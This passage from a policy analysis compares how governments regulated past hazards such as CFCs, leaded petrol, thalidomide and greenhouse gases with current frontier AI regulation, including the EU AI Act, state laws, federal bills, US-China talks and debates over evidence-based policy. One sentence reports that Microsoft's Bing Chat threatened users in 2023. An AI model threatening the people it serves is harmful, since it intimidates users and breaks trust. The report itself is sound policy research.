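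No experiment has shown that models become dangerous at 10²⁵ calculations. A company can estimate computing power before training begins, but it is only a rough substitute for capability, so the Act also lets the European Commission consider other measures, such as test results and the number of business users. A scientific panel of independent experts can issue a "qualified alert" about a model below the threshold if they suspect that it poses a systemic risk, or about any general-purpose model if they suspect that it poses a specific risk in the EU.

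Under the Act, scientists can use an alert to formally bring new evidence to the Commission, which already has the power to act on it. An alert does not itself restrict a model, and the Commission decides whether to investigate and what to do. California has no equivalent, because its Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature make changes.

The duties for new general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. Providers of models already on the market at that time have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and can now demand documents, test a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw the model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

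The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models resulted more from timing than from a finding of harm. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, had no separate rules for these models. ChatGPT was released while the European Parliament was still working on the text, and the Parliament added the rules in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules with codes of conduct, partly to protect their own young AI companies, but they agreed to a compromise in December. ChatGPT was a focusing event because it made a new capability visible when legislators already had a bill to amend. Kingdon's theory explains this sequence well, apart from the late resistance, which is explained by national interest.

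### New York and Illinois

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states. New York's law partly supports that description. The state's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, in June 2025. That version set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Brookings. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53 and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million.

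New York kept some stronger provisions. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, who must report safety incidents within 72 hours. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois passed a frontier AI law in 2026. When the California report appeared a year earlier, legislators in both states were considering annual outside audits as well as published safety plans.

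New York had no separate evidence justifying lighter penalties than its legislature had approved in June. The California law had shown what companies would accept, and similar rules in several states are cheaper for companies to follow than different ones.

### Voluntary measures and federal bills

Federal policy has been less stable. President Biden issued an executive order in October 2023 that required developers to report very large training runs to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and he threatened to withhold some federal money from states that passed them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, so SB 53 remained in force.

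Trump's order of June 2026 relied on voluntary cooperation. In September, after the summer's AI incidents, he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, so a company that left an audit unfinished would risk embarrassment but not a fine, and a future president could drop the accord as easily as Trump dropped Biden's order.

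*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Her version would require more reports of safety incidents and add disclosure and audit rules for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. It would override state laws only if they were less strict. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte of California, has not yet accepted the changes.

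In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models to a federal testing programme before release. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has proposed letting the government halt the release of models that pose a catastrophic risk. These proposals revive parts of SB 1047, and the testing programme would bring US regulation of AI closer to that of medicines.

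The elections of 3 November 2026 improved the prospects for such bills. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. The poll does not show how many of them were worried about catastrophic risks, since many people object to data centres for using electricity, water and land.

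The Democrats still don't have large enough majorities to pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Bills from the present Congress will also lapse in January 2027, and members will have to introduce them again to pass them. According to Lau and colleagues, some incoming committee leaders are already resisting a special House committee on AI because it would reduce their own authority. A similar dispute over who should be in charge helped defeat the genetic engineering bills of 1977 and 1978.

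Democrats and Republicans in the House have nevertheless formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members. They plan to help write bills and to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions. If another serious incident occurs, the caucus's supporters may have a proposal ready.

### Evidence in public comments

When a federal agency proposes a rule, it normally has to invite and consider public comments. Critics fear that AI companies could use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material that nobody else can check. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) tested part of this claim by counting the sources that different groups cited.

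One study looked at citations in comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information on AI from ten federal agencies. Removing very short comments, duplicates and unreadable files reduced the number of comments from 13,698 to 2,664. A language model was used to find the citations. It was reasonably accurate when checked against 107 comments that people had marked by hand, scoring about 0.81 to 0.86 out of 1.

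Long comments naturally contain more citations, so Tran and colleagues adjusted for length. They also allowed for differences between individual organisations and between proposals. Their results imply this equation:

expected citations = 4.01 × r × (L / L₀)^1.26

Here L is the number of words in the comment, L₀ is a typical length, and r compares each group with businesses. According to the equation, a comment twice as long has about 2.4 times as many citations. The values of r were these:

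| Who wrote the comment | r | Expected citations at typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Government body | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. About 42 per cent of all citations to research were to preprints, papers that have not yet passed peer review, and this share did not differ reliably between groups. Of the preprints cited, 43.5 per cent were later published in a peer-reviewed journal or conference.

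Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite their own work more than other commenters did, but found no reliable difference. Most self-citations came from a few organisations of several kinds, with 38 commenters (5 per cent of the total) making 55 per cent of them.

The results count against the simplest version of the critics' claim, at least for written comments. They do not show that companies have little influence, because companies also lobby in private, testify to Congress, and publish system cards that shape what everyone else cites. Tran and colleagues suggest that industry may be calling for "evidence-based policymaking" to delay rules, but citation counts cannot establish that motive.

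The measure also has weaknesses that could make businesses look worse. "Business" includes any company that commented, so it does not isolate AI developers. Tran and colleagues excluded reports attached to comments, and a website citation could refer to a serious technical report. They also did not examine what each citation was for or whether officials changed a rule because of it. Many of the proposals have not yet led to regulation, so there was often no outcome to study.

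### Talks between the United States and China

Most leading AI developers are in the United States or China, so an effective international agreement would need both. In September 2026, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that they also planned a dialogue on AI for November.

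Neither the United States nor China accepted limits on its models. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" because it was well ahead of China. A joint limit has an obvious drawback and an uncertain benefit for a government that believes this. In Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's terms, the United States behaved like a dragger, although nobody can yet measure how vulnerable either country is to AI.

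The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In its official summary, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. The two governments announced no limits or inspections. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

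The United States did make a binding AI rule that week, but it was meant to restrict China's access to technology. On 16 November the Commerce Department limited Chinese developers' ability to rent advanced American chips through data centres abroad. China objected and threatened countermeasures. Members of both parties in Congress are trying to add stricter chip controls to the annual defence bill. Several bills were already in draft that autumn, and they gained support after reports of suspected chip smuggling through Megaspeed, a Singapore customer of the chip maker Nvidia. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that China's account of the Shenzhen meeting did not mention chips, and quotes the economist Guo Shan, who thinks the Democratic victories have left Trump less able to deliver what he promises Xi.

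## Which conditions recur across the cases

Binding rules on frontier AI came about a year after the first prominent warning, while leaded petrol went without a lasting national limit for half a century. Nine conditions might explain such differences. For each case, the entries describe the situation when governments adopted the rule in the first row:

| | CFCs | Leaded petrol | Thalidomide | Fallout | Genetic engineering | Greenhouse gases | Frontier AI |
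|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule compared | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | US limits, 1973 | US drug law, 1962 | Test ban, 1963 | European directives, 1990 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | EU AI Act, 2024 |
| Harm measured or predicted | Both | Both | Measured | Both | Predicted | Both | Mostly predicted |
| Agreed mechanism | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Focusing event | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
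| Substitute available | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | None needed |
| Few producers | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Industry divided | Yes | Yes | No | No industry | No | Little | Partly |
| Leading state gains from acting alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Unknown |
| Compliance detectable | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Mostly | Partly |
| Legal authority or draft already in place | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
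| Outcome | Worldwide phase-out | US ban for road vehicles by 1996 | Proof of safety and effect before sale | Tests moved underground | Consent before release | World emissions still rose | Too early to tell |
| Years from first serious evidence to first binding rule | 4 | 50 | 1 | 9 | 4 | 18 | 1 |

Several entries are debatable. ChatGPT counts as a focusing event although it revealed an ability rather than a harm, and the Cuban missile crisis counts although it was about war rather than fallout. The 1924 deaths don't count as one for leaded petrol because they came 49 years before the American limits.

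### How long governments took

The measured delay depends heavily on the start date. The case studies in the second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), on how governments responded to hazards, covered the question of when the first plausible early warning appeared, according to slides published by CHE (2013), a health and environment network. Similarly, each start date below marks the earliest warning of the relevant harm that specialists or officials took seriously at the time, even if many disagreed with it. City and state rules do not count as the first binding rule.

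| Case | Start | First binding rule | Delay | Another reasonable count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | June 1974: Molina and Rowland's calculation | US spray-can ban, 1978 | 4 years | 13 years to the Montreal Protocol |
| Leaded petrol | October 1922: Clark's warning about street dust | West German and US limits, 1972–73 | 50 years | 8 years from Patterson's 1965 article |
| Thalidomide | November 1961: Lenz's warning | US drug law, 1962 | 11 months | 15 years to West Germany's approval law |
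| Fallout | March 1954: Castle Bravo | Test ban, 1963 | 9 years | 6 years from Lewis's estimate |
| Genetic engineering | July 1974: Berg's letter | British duty to notify, 1978 | 4 years | 16 years to the European directives; no US statute |
| Greenhouse gases | 1979: the Charney report | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 18 years | 7 years from the first IPCC report |
| Frontier AI | May 2023: the statement on extinction | EU AI Act, 2024 | 1 year | The Act preceded the test results of 2025 |

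Arrhenius's calculation of 1896 would make the delay for greenhouse gases a century, but he did not present the warming as a danger.

Stronger evidence did not reliably bring faster rules. The two shortest delays were for thalidomide, where doctors could see the injury at birth, and frontier AI, where most of the feared harm is still a prediction. A rule's requirements seem to matter more. The American spray-can ban came quickly because alternatives already existed, and the EU's AI rules let companies keep selling their models. The three treaties took 9 to 18 years, while the first national or EU rules took four years or less, except for leaded petrol. A treaty has to satisfy governments that disagree about who should pay, and any of them can refuse to join.

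### Testing each condition

A condition is necessary if no rule appears without it, and sufficient if a rule always follows when it is present. One counterexample refutes either claim.

| Condition | A rule came without it | No rule came despite it |
|---|---|---|
| Measured harm | US spray-can ban, 1978 | Leaded petrol after the 1924 deaths |
| Agreed mechanism | US drug law, 1962 | US climate bill, 2010 |
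| Focusing event | US lead limits, 1973 | Leaded petrol after the 1924 deaths |
| Substitute | Kyoto Protocol | Leaded petrol in the 1920s |
| Few producers | US drug law, 1962 | Leaded petrol in the 1920s |
| Divided industry | US drug law, 1962 | US climate bill, 2010 |
| Leading state gains from acting alone | Test ban, 1963 | Leaded petrol in many countries, for decades |
| Detectable compliance | The ban on tests in space | Underground tests after the late 1960s |
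| Legal authority or draft | No clear case | US genetic engineering bills, 1977–78 |

Thalidomide shows that regulators can act without knowing how a product causes harm. Nobody in 1962 knew how the drug stunted limbs, but the evidence that it did was convincing. With greenhouse gases, scientists had understood the mechanism for decades when the 2010 bill failed in the Senate.

That bill also shows that a divided industry is not sufficient for binding regulation. Binding rules followed or became stricter when car makers wanted unleaded petrol, when American CFC producers wanted their European competitors to face the same limits, and when European supermarkets dropped GM ingredients. But in 2007 DuPont, General Electric and other large companies publicly asked Congress to cap greenhouse gas emissions, and Congress never did. The coal and oil companies that opposed a cap had far more to lose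 than Ethyl did, and many states depended on them.

Only the last condition in the table has no clear exception among the cases that led to regulation. This is partly trivial, because every statute begins as a draft. The more interesting claim is that the draft or legal power existed before public attention arrived, as it did with Kefauver's bill, the Western draft of the test ban and the Commission's first version of the AI Act. In 1924 the United States had neither a draft law on leaded petrol nor the power to regulate it. Still, many drafts never become law, including the genetic engineering bills.

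Focusing events also showed little link to policy change in a much larger sample. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) covered floods, storms and other natural disasters in 85 countries. Governments had scored their own progress on 22 measures for reducing disaster risk, from 1 to 5. The researchers compared each country's disasters, deaths, people affected and economic losses from 2007 to 2011 with its long-term average, then checked how far its scores had risen by 2011 to 2015.

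Countries with unusually bad disasters improved their scores no more than the others, and on several measures slightly less. The result held when Nohrstedt and colleagues allowed for income, type of disaster and starting score. Individual countries differed a great deal. Chile and Japan both had disasters that were unusually deadly by their own historical standards, but Chile's scores rose much more than Japan's.

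Governments may score their own work too generously, and an average of 22 measures could hide one important law. Preparing for floods also differs from regulating an industry that resists. The study is still evidence against the general claim that disasters produce reform, but it does not show that the thalidomide disaster made no difference in 1962, when a bill was already pending.

### National rules, treaties and rules that last

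The conditions for a national rule differ from those for a treaty. Within a country, a legislature or agency can impose a loss on an industry without its consent. In three of the American cases, the Clean Air Act let outsiders sue the EPA when it delayed, a feature that is not among the nine conditions. Lawsuits led to a deadline for the lead rule of 1973, a settlement on CFCs in the 1980s and the Supreme Court's greenhouse gas ruling of 2007. Evidence is harder for officials to ignore when the law obliges them to respond to it. The burden of proof also matters. The FDA kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly finding the company's application incomplete, without having to show that the drug was dangerous.

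No one can compel a government to join a treaty. The states that mattered most supported both the Montreal Protocol and the test ban, and each state could tell fairly well whether the others were complying. A treaty can become binding without the main polluters' support, as the Kyoto Protocol did, but it will not bind those polluters.

In *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, Breitmeier, Underdal and Young (2011) compared two databases in which experts had coded 14 and 23 international agreements, nearly all of them environmental, on dozens of characteristics. In the smaller database, the probability that states would substantially change their behaviour was 95 per cent under the best conditions: little conflict of interest, a fairly well-understood problem, and strong institutions and leadership. It was 11 per cent when there was strong conflict, great uncertainty and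 weak institutions.

In that database, conflict of interest did the most damage when scientists were also uncertain, and it was not decisive by itself. This suggests that research can help make a difficult treaty work. The climate agreements fit this pattern poorly, since they have done badly even though scientists understand the problem well.

Both databases include only agreements that exist, so they cannot explain why governments sometimes fail to reach one. Dimitrov (2006), in *Science and international environmental policy*, avoided this problem by comparing ozone and air pollution, which had treaties, with forests and coral reefs, which had no comparable treaty. In a 2003 article in *International Studies Quarterly*, he had argued that knowledge of a problem's consequences across borders matters most. Governments knew that forests were disappearing, but not how much one country's losses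 would harm another. This helps to explain why some well-documented problems never lead to a treaty, but it doesn't explain the case of greenhouse gases, whose effects plainly cross borders.

Adopting a treaty also doesn't guarantee results. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties, pooled the 82 better ones, and concluded, in the words of their title, that *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*. The exceptions were treaties on trade and finance, and treaties with enforcement mechanisms. Montreal fits this pattern because of its trade restrictions. The test ban fits it less well, since its three original members gave up atmospheric tests even though the treaty contained no penalties.

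Rules have lasted best where repeal would hurt somebody powerful. By the 1990s DuPont was selling substitutes for CFCs, so it had no reason to want the old market back. Legal form also affects how easily a rule can be undone. Presidents could cancel American membership of the Paris Agreement and Biden's AI order because presidents alone had made those commitments, whereas Congress would have to repeal the 1962 drug law.

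Evidence sometimes protects an existing rule from being weakened, but not always. In 1982 the EPA considered relaxing the limits on lead in petrol but tightened them instead, after a national survey linked petrol to lead in people's blood. In 2026 the agency repealed the endangerment finding on greenhouse gases even though the evidence for it had grown stronger, because the agency now relied mainly on a legal argument that could not be rebutted with better data.

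Not every rule should be permanent. NIH relaxed its containment levels as the feared epidemics became less plausible, while the parties to the Montreal Protocol repeatedly tightened its controls. Both could change their rules without starting again.

### How often precaution is mistaken

The seven cases contain many warnings that governments heeded late and few that were wrong. The European Environment Agency's first volume (2001) had the same bias, since all its cases were failures to act. Its editors asked industry for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they considered suitable. The second volume therefore included *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a review of the question by Hansen and Tickner.

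They searched books, articles and websites, interviewed experts, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called over-regulation. To qualify as a false alarm, a case had to meet two tests. A government must have taken regulatory action against a suspected risk, and later evidence must have given at least "high confidence", meaning 67 per cent or more, that the activity did not pose that risk. They relied on international scientific reviews where these existed, then on national ones, and otherwise on the research literature. Their list divides as follows:

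| Category | Cases | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence of a hazard and of exposure to it | Acid rain |
| Undecided | 32 | Uncertain hazard or exposure, or disputed evidence | Mobile phones |
| Never regulated | 11 | An alarm but no government action | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Risk defined too narrowly | 7 | The critics overlooked another hazard | Nuclear power |
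| Trade-off between risks | 6 | Reducing one risk could increase another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Both tests met | Saccharin |

Ozone depletion and global warming are among the 28 real risks, and GM organisms are among the 32 undecided cases.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with failures to act, but their count supports only the narrower conclusion that people who complain of over-regulation often choose poor examples. Measuring how often precaution is mistaken would require a sample of all precautionary rules, including those nobody has complained about. The rate also depends on the denominator. The 4 false alarms are about 5 per cent of all 88 cases, but about 12 per cent of the 32 classified as either real risks or false alarms.

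The definition also requires anyone who alleges a false alarm to prove it, because uncertain cases do not count. In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), Louis Anthony Cox objected that an earlier version of the review called some risks "real" on the basis of disputed statistical associations or regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions. A risk that does not exist could be classified as real this way. Accepting his objection would move some cases from "real" to "undecided" without necessarily adding many false alarms.

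Two of the four false alarms led to actions that did not restrict a technology. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture encouraged farmers to plant more maize because it wrongly expected a plant disease to destroy much of the harvest again, and in 1976 the government set out to vaccinate the whole American population against swine flu. The other two led to a warning label on saccharin, which caused bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people, and to the FDA's long reluctance to approve food irradiation.

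Swine flu is the most instructive case because agreement among experts, a sudden event and a ready plan led to fast action, as Haas and Kingdon would expect, but on a forecast that proved wrong. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died. Three theories about flu cycles suggested that a pandemic was coming, and nearly all the official advisers favoured mass vaccination. One adviser suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the committee never properly discussed this. About 40 million people received the vaccine before the programme stopped. The pandemic did not come, and vaccinated people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, at several times the usual rate.

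Hansen and Tickner add that the mistakes over saccharin and irradiation did little damage because consumers had alternatives. A substitute makes a rule easier to pass and also limits the harm if the rule turns out to be unnecessary. Europe's caution over GM crops did Europeans little harm for the same reason.

Genetic engineering is the closest of the seven cases to a false alarm. The strictest NIH containment levels of 1976 guarded against epidemics that did not occur and that most biologists now think were impossible.

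### What seven cases cannot settle

Nine conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 512 ways, and seven cases cover at most seven of those combinations. The conditions also tend to occur together. For example, an industry with few producers has few factories to watch, so compliance is easier to detect. With CFCs, nearly every condition was at least partly present, so the case cannot show which of them mattered. Breitmeier and colleagues used a method designed to find effective combinations of conditions, but they had many more observations.

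Hindsight affects the coding. Refrigerator makers could not buy a substitute for CFCs in 1987, but it is easy to say now that one was coming, because one later arrived. Start dates have the same weakness, since people remember the early warnings that turned out to be right. The seven cases are also all famous, and most of the evidence comes from the United States and Europe. A different seven might include a risk that a government controlled before the public had heard of it.

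Even with these limits, a single well-documented counterexample still refutes a claim that a condition is necessary or sufficient. But a condition with no counterexamples, such as having a draft or legal power in advance, may have none only because the sample is small.

### The verdict on the four explanations

Stigler's theory of concentrated industries best explains why leaded petrol escaped regulation for fifty years, and it fits the weakening of California's AI bill. Most of the apparent exceptions are consistent with the theory, since General Motors wanted unleaded fuel and DuPont expected to sell substitutes. The theory fails most clearly on the 1962 drug law, when a united industry had to accept expensive testing after the public became alarmed. It also explains little about the test ban, which involved no industry.

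Kingdon's theory of policy windows is the best guide to timing. It accounts for the speed of the 1962 law, the test ban of 1963 after four years of failed offers, and the EU's decision to add general-purpose AI to a bill already under debate. It explains the American lead rule poorly, since the EPA issued that rule during an oil shortage, and it adds little on the European directives of 1990, which followed no sudden event. It also does not predict how strict a rule will be.

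Sprinz and Vaahtoranta's theory of national interest predicts the American positions on the Montreal and Kyoto protocols, and it fits a test ban that required little sacrifice from the superpowers. It fails to explain two delays where the obstacle was domestic. Every country could protect its own children from leaded petrol by acting alone, yet many waited for decades. West Germany had far more thalidomide victims than the United States but took 15 years to require proof of safety and effectiveness.

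Haas's epistemic communities are the weakest explanation on their own. They help to explain why governments moved so quickly from a 50 per cent cut in CFCs to a phase-out. But treaties on greenhouse gases became weaker even though experts agreed, and governments adopted binding rules on fallout and frontier AI even though experts disagreed. American biologists, who were fairly united, used their influence to stop a law. Scientists can also delay regulation by demanding very strong evidence before they accept that something causes harm, as several did over leaded petrol and fallout. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* criticises scientists who do this.

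All four explanations give little weight to the power of particular states. *Interests, Power, Knowledge* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, 1996) treats power-based theories as a separate school of thought about why international agreements form. The United States pushed other countries towards the Montreal Protocol but weakened the climate treaties by resisting or leaving them, and no comparable difference in the science explains why.

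The explanations work better together because they account for different things. Interests within and between countries largely determine whether a strict rule is possible, and windows of opportunity affect when it passes. Evidence has had the most influence where it changed what people thought they stood to lose. West Germans accepted the cost of catalytic converters after learning that their own forests were dying, and the Reagan administration tightened the lead limits after its economists calculated that the benefits were many times the cost.

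## Whether the lessons transfer to frontier AI

Nobody yet knows how much harm frontier AI could do to people, so the argument over regulating it is largely about evidence. Some researchers want rules now to obtain better evidence, while others want evidence before they accept restrictive rules. Some campaigners want a treaty to stop the work they consider most dangerous, without waiting for proof of the danger.

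### The evidence dilemma

Legislators who face the evidence dilemma must choose between acting early and waiting for proof. A simple calculation shows what that choice depends on. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, H the extra harm from waiting for proof, and C the cost of a rule that turns out to be unnecessary. If the rule works, acting early has the lower expected cost when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

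If waiting would do 99 times as much damage as an unnecessary rule, acting early is worthwhile whenever p exceeds 1 per cent. In the American ban on CFC spray cans, C was small because other sprays already existed. In the swine flu programme of 1976, C was larger than officials expected because the vaccine harmed people. With frontier AI, experts disagree most about p. The formula is easy to abuse because anyone who imagines a large enough H can justify almost any rule.

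### Rules that produce evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong evidence before any regulation would repeat the delays in regulating tobacco and fossil fuels. It compares a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence" with members of Congress who opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and criticised its "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks".

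In their view, the existing evidence is also biased, because companies decide what to disclose. In early 2023, Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some users. Microsoft corrected the problem but never published a report on the cause. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, because a court might later see the document.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They argue that ignorance about AI's risks can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but is a reason to adopt process rules, which are cheaper and produce information. They list 15 such measures, including registration of models, independent risk assessments and incident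 reports. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined fully required independent risk assessments.

Casper and colleagues expect two objections. The first is that the measures are burdensome, and they reply that leading developers have already promised to take the most demanding ones. The second is that the information would lead to stricter rules later. They answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is the purpose of evidence-based policy.

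The history of leaded petrol supports their main claim. Under the Kehoe standard, the fuel stayed on sale for decades because its critics could not obtain the proof its makers demanded. But process rules can also replace stronger regulation. The American cigarette warning of 1966 was a process rule by this definition, and it overrode stricter state proposals. A duty to produce evidence is therefore more useful if the law also specifies who must act on the results, as the Clean Air Act did.

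*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others, held that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues call the article's goals too vague to guide anyone and object that five of the seventeen had company ties that it did not disclose. Such ties are a good reason to check an argument, though they do not refute it. The article later included a note that several of the seventeen had unlisted affiliations.

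The California report of 2025, which Bommasani helped to lead, is closer to Casper's position. Bommasani and colleagues do not ask for the randomised trials that medicine relies on, because the science of testing AI is too immature. They want policy to generate evidence as well as follow it. The remaining disagreement with Casper is mainly about substantive rules, where they would concentrate on marginal risk. That idea can also be used to argue for waiting. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants no new kind of AI regulation until people understand the marginal risks.

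### The case for resilience

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, predict in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will affect the economy slowly. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, replies to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unpredictable abilities could justify stopping companies from selling some products. Kapoor and Narayanan consider a measure more extraordinary the more it restricts an activity before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens companies for what other people might do with their products, and bypasses the normal process of government.

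Kapoor and Narayanan's main objection is practical. Governments were able to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, at enormous cost, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. The methods for building AI, however, are widely known, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that models anyone can download are at most months behind the best ones. To contain a dangerous capability, a government would have to license new models and restrict downloadable ones, then tighten its controls as training became cheaper.

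Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, society's capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Governments could help hospitals, schools and power companies find weaknesses in their software, and improve the screening of orders for synthetic biological material. These measures would also work against attackers who do not use AI. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that in the 1990s the American government restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released such software. Courts and officials later lifted the restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption.

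*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that gradual early effects do not show that AI is continuous with past technologies. It accepts that the policy conclusions of the work it replies to may be right, but because defences must keep up with increasingly capable attackers.

The history of medicines also poses a problem for Kapoor and Narayanan, because it shows that precaution can be an ordinary part of regulation. The American drug law of 1938 restricts products before anyone has shown harm, yet Congress passed it through the normal process and later made it stricter. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that precaution is sometimes justified, and they admit that resilience needs many agencies to spend money and cooperate, which the federal government does badly. They also support transparency, audits and legal protection for safety research, so they agree with Casper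 and colleagues on many process rules.

### The nuclear analogy

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) go much further than either group. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, they propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would prevent anyone from training a model with more than an agreed amount of computing. Chips would have built-in limits, a registry would track who owned them, and governments would restrict their production and sale. They cite the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons among their precedents. They concede that some of the hardware is not ready and do not assume that governments are willing.

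The Montreal Protocol is a weaker precedent for a treaty on frontier AI than its success suggests, because CFCs had few producers and substitutes were already being developed. The weapons treaties dealt with harder problems, but they covered products that civilians hardly need, whereas the same AI model can write software, answer medical questions and help a hacker.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The works cover the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Many discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Most of these give reasons to doubt that a direct copy would work. Software is harder to monitor than uranium, private companies lead the research, and governments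 do not agree about the danger of AI the way they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

Hatz nevertheless concludes that the analogy is useful because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows which approaches failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Hatz included only works that made recommendations for AI, which favours this conclusion. But some of the lessons are specific enough to apply. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. Boudreaux and colleagues infer that rivals will also reject an AI agreement that locks in one country's advantage.

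In another study in the review, Toby Ord doubts that a leading AI developer could keep its methods secret long enough to finish its safety research just before building a very powerful system. His reason is that Soviet spies penetrated even the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

### Testing the predictions

The chemists who predicted ozone loss in 1974 could measure each reaction in a laboratory and later compare their forecasts with measurements of the atmosphere. No equation connects an AI model's test score with the number of people someone might kill with its help. Genetic engineering in 1974 is more like AI, because experts could describe a chain of events that would lead to disaster but did not know how likely each step was. Biologists then tested some of the steps, and NIH relaxed its rules when the results were reassuring.

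AI researchers can also test separate steps, for example whether a model helps beginners through one stage of laboratory work. Early rules should therefore specify which results would loosen or tighten them. However, AI models can become more capable from one version to the next, which the laboratory bacteria did not do between experiments, so a reassuring result for one model is weak evidence about its successor.

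A long period without accidents is also weak evidence of safety. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle *Challenger* flew successfully nine times before it broke apart in 1986, and that these successes contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings.

Developers hold most of the evidence about their own models, much as the lead industry paid for nearly all research on leaded petrol. AI companies have been more open than the Ethyl Corporation was, since they publish some results that make their products look dangerous. But they choose most of the tests, and many forbid users from trying to defeat a model's safeguards, which independent testers need to do. The American drug law of 1962 dealt with a similar problem by specifying what kind of study a company must submit. An equivalent law for AI would set standards for the tests and give outside researchers legal access to the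 models.

### Substitutes and producers

Greenhouse gases are the closest precedent for frontier AI's lack of substitutes. Nobody can offer a product that does everything a frontier model does but is useless to an attacker, just as nobody had a cheap replacement for coal and oil when the Kyoto Protocol was adopted in 1997. A limit on capability would take away what customers pay for, and Kyoto suggests that the countries with the most to lose would refuse to join a treaty that imposed one.

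Most current AI laws avoid this problem because they regulate how companies develop and release models. Similarly, the superpowers could accept the test ban because they could keep developing weapons by testing underground. Governments are much more likely to limit capability itself if developers find cheap safeguards, or if officials come to fear a capability more than they want it.

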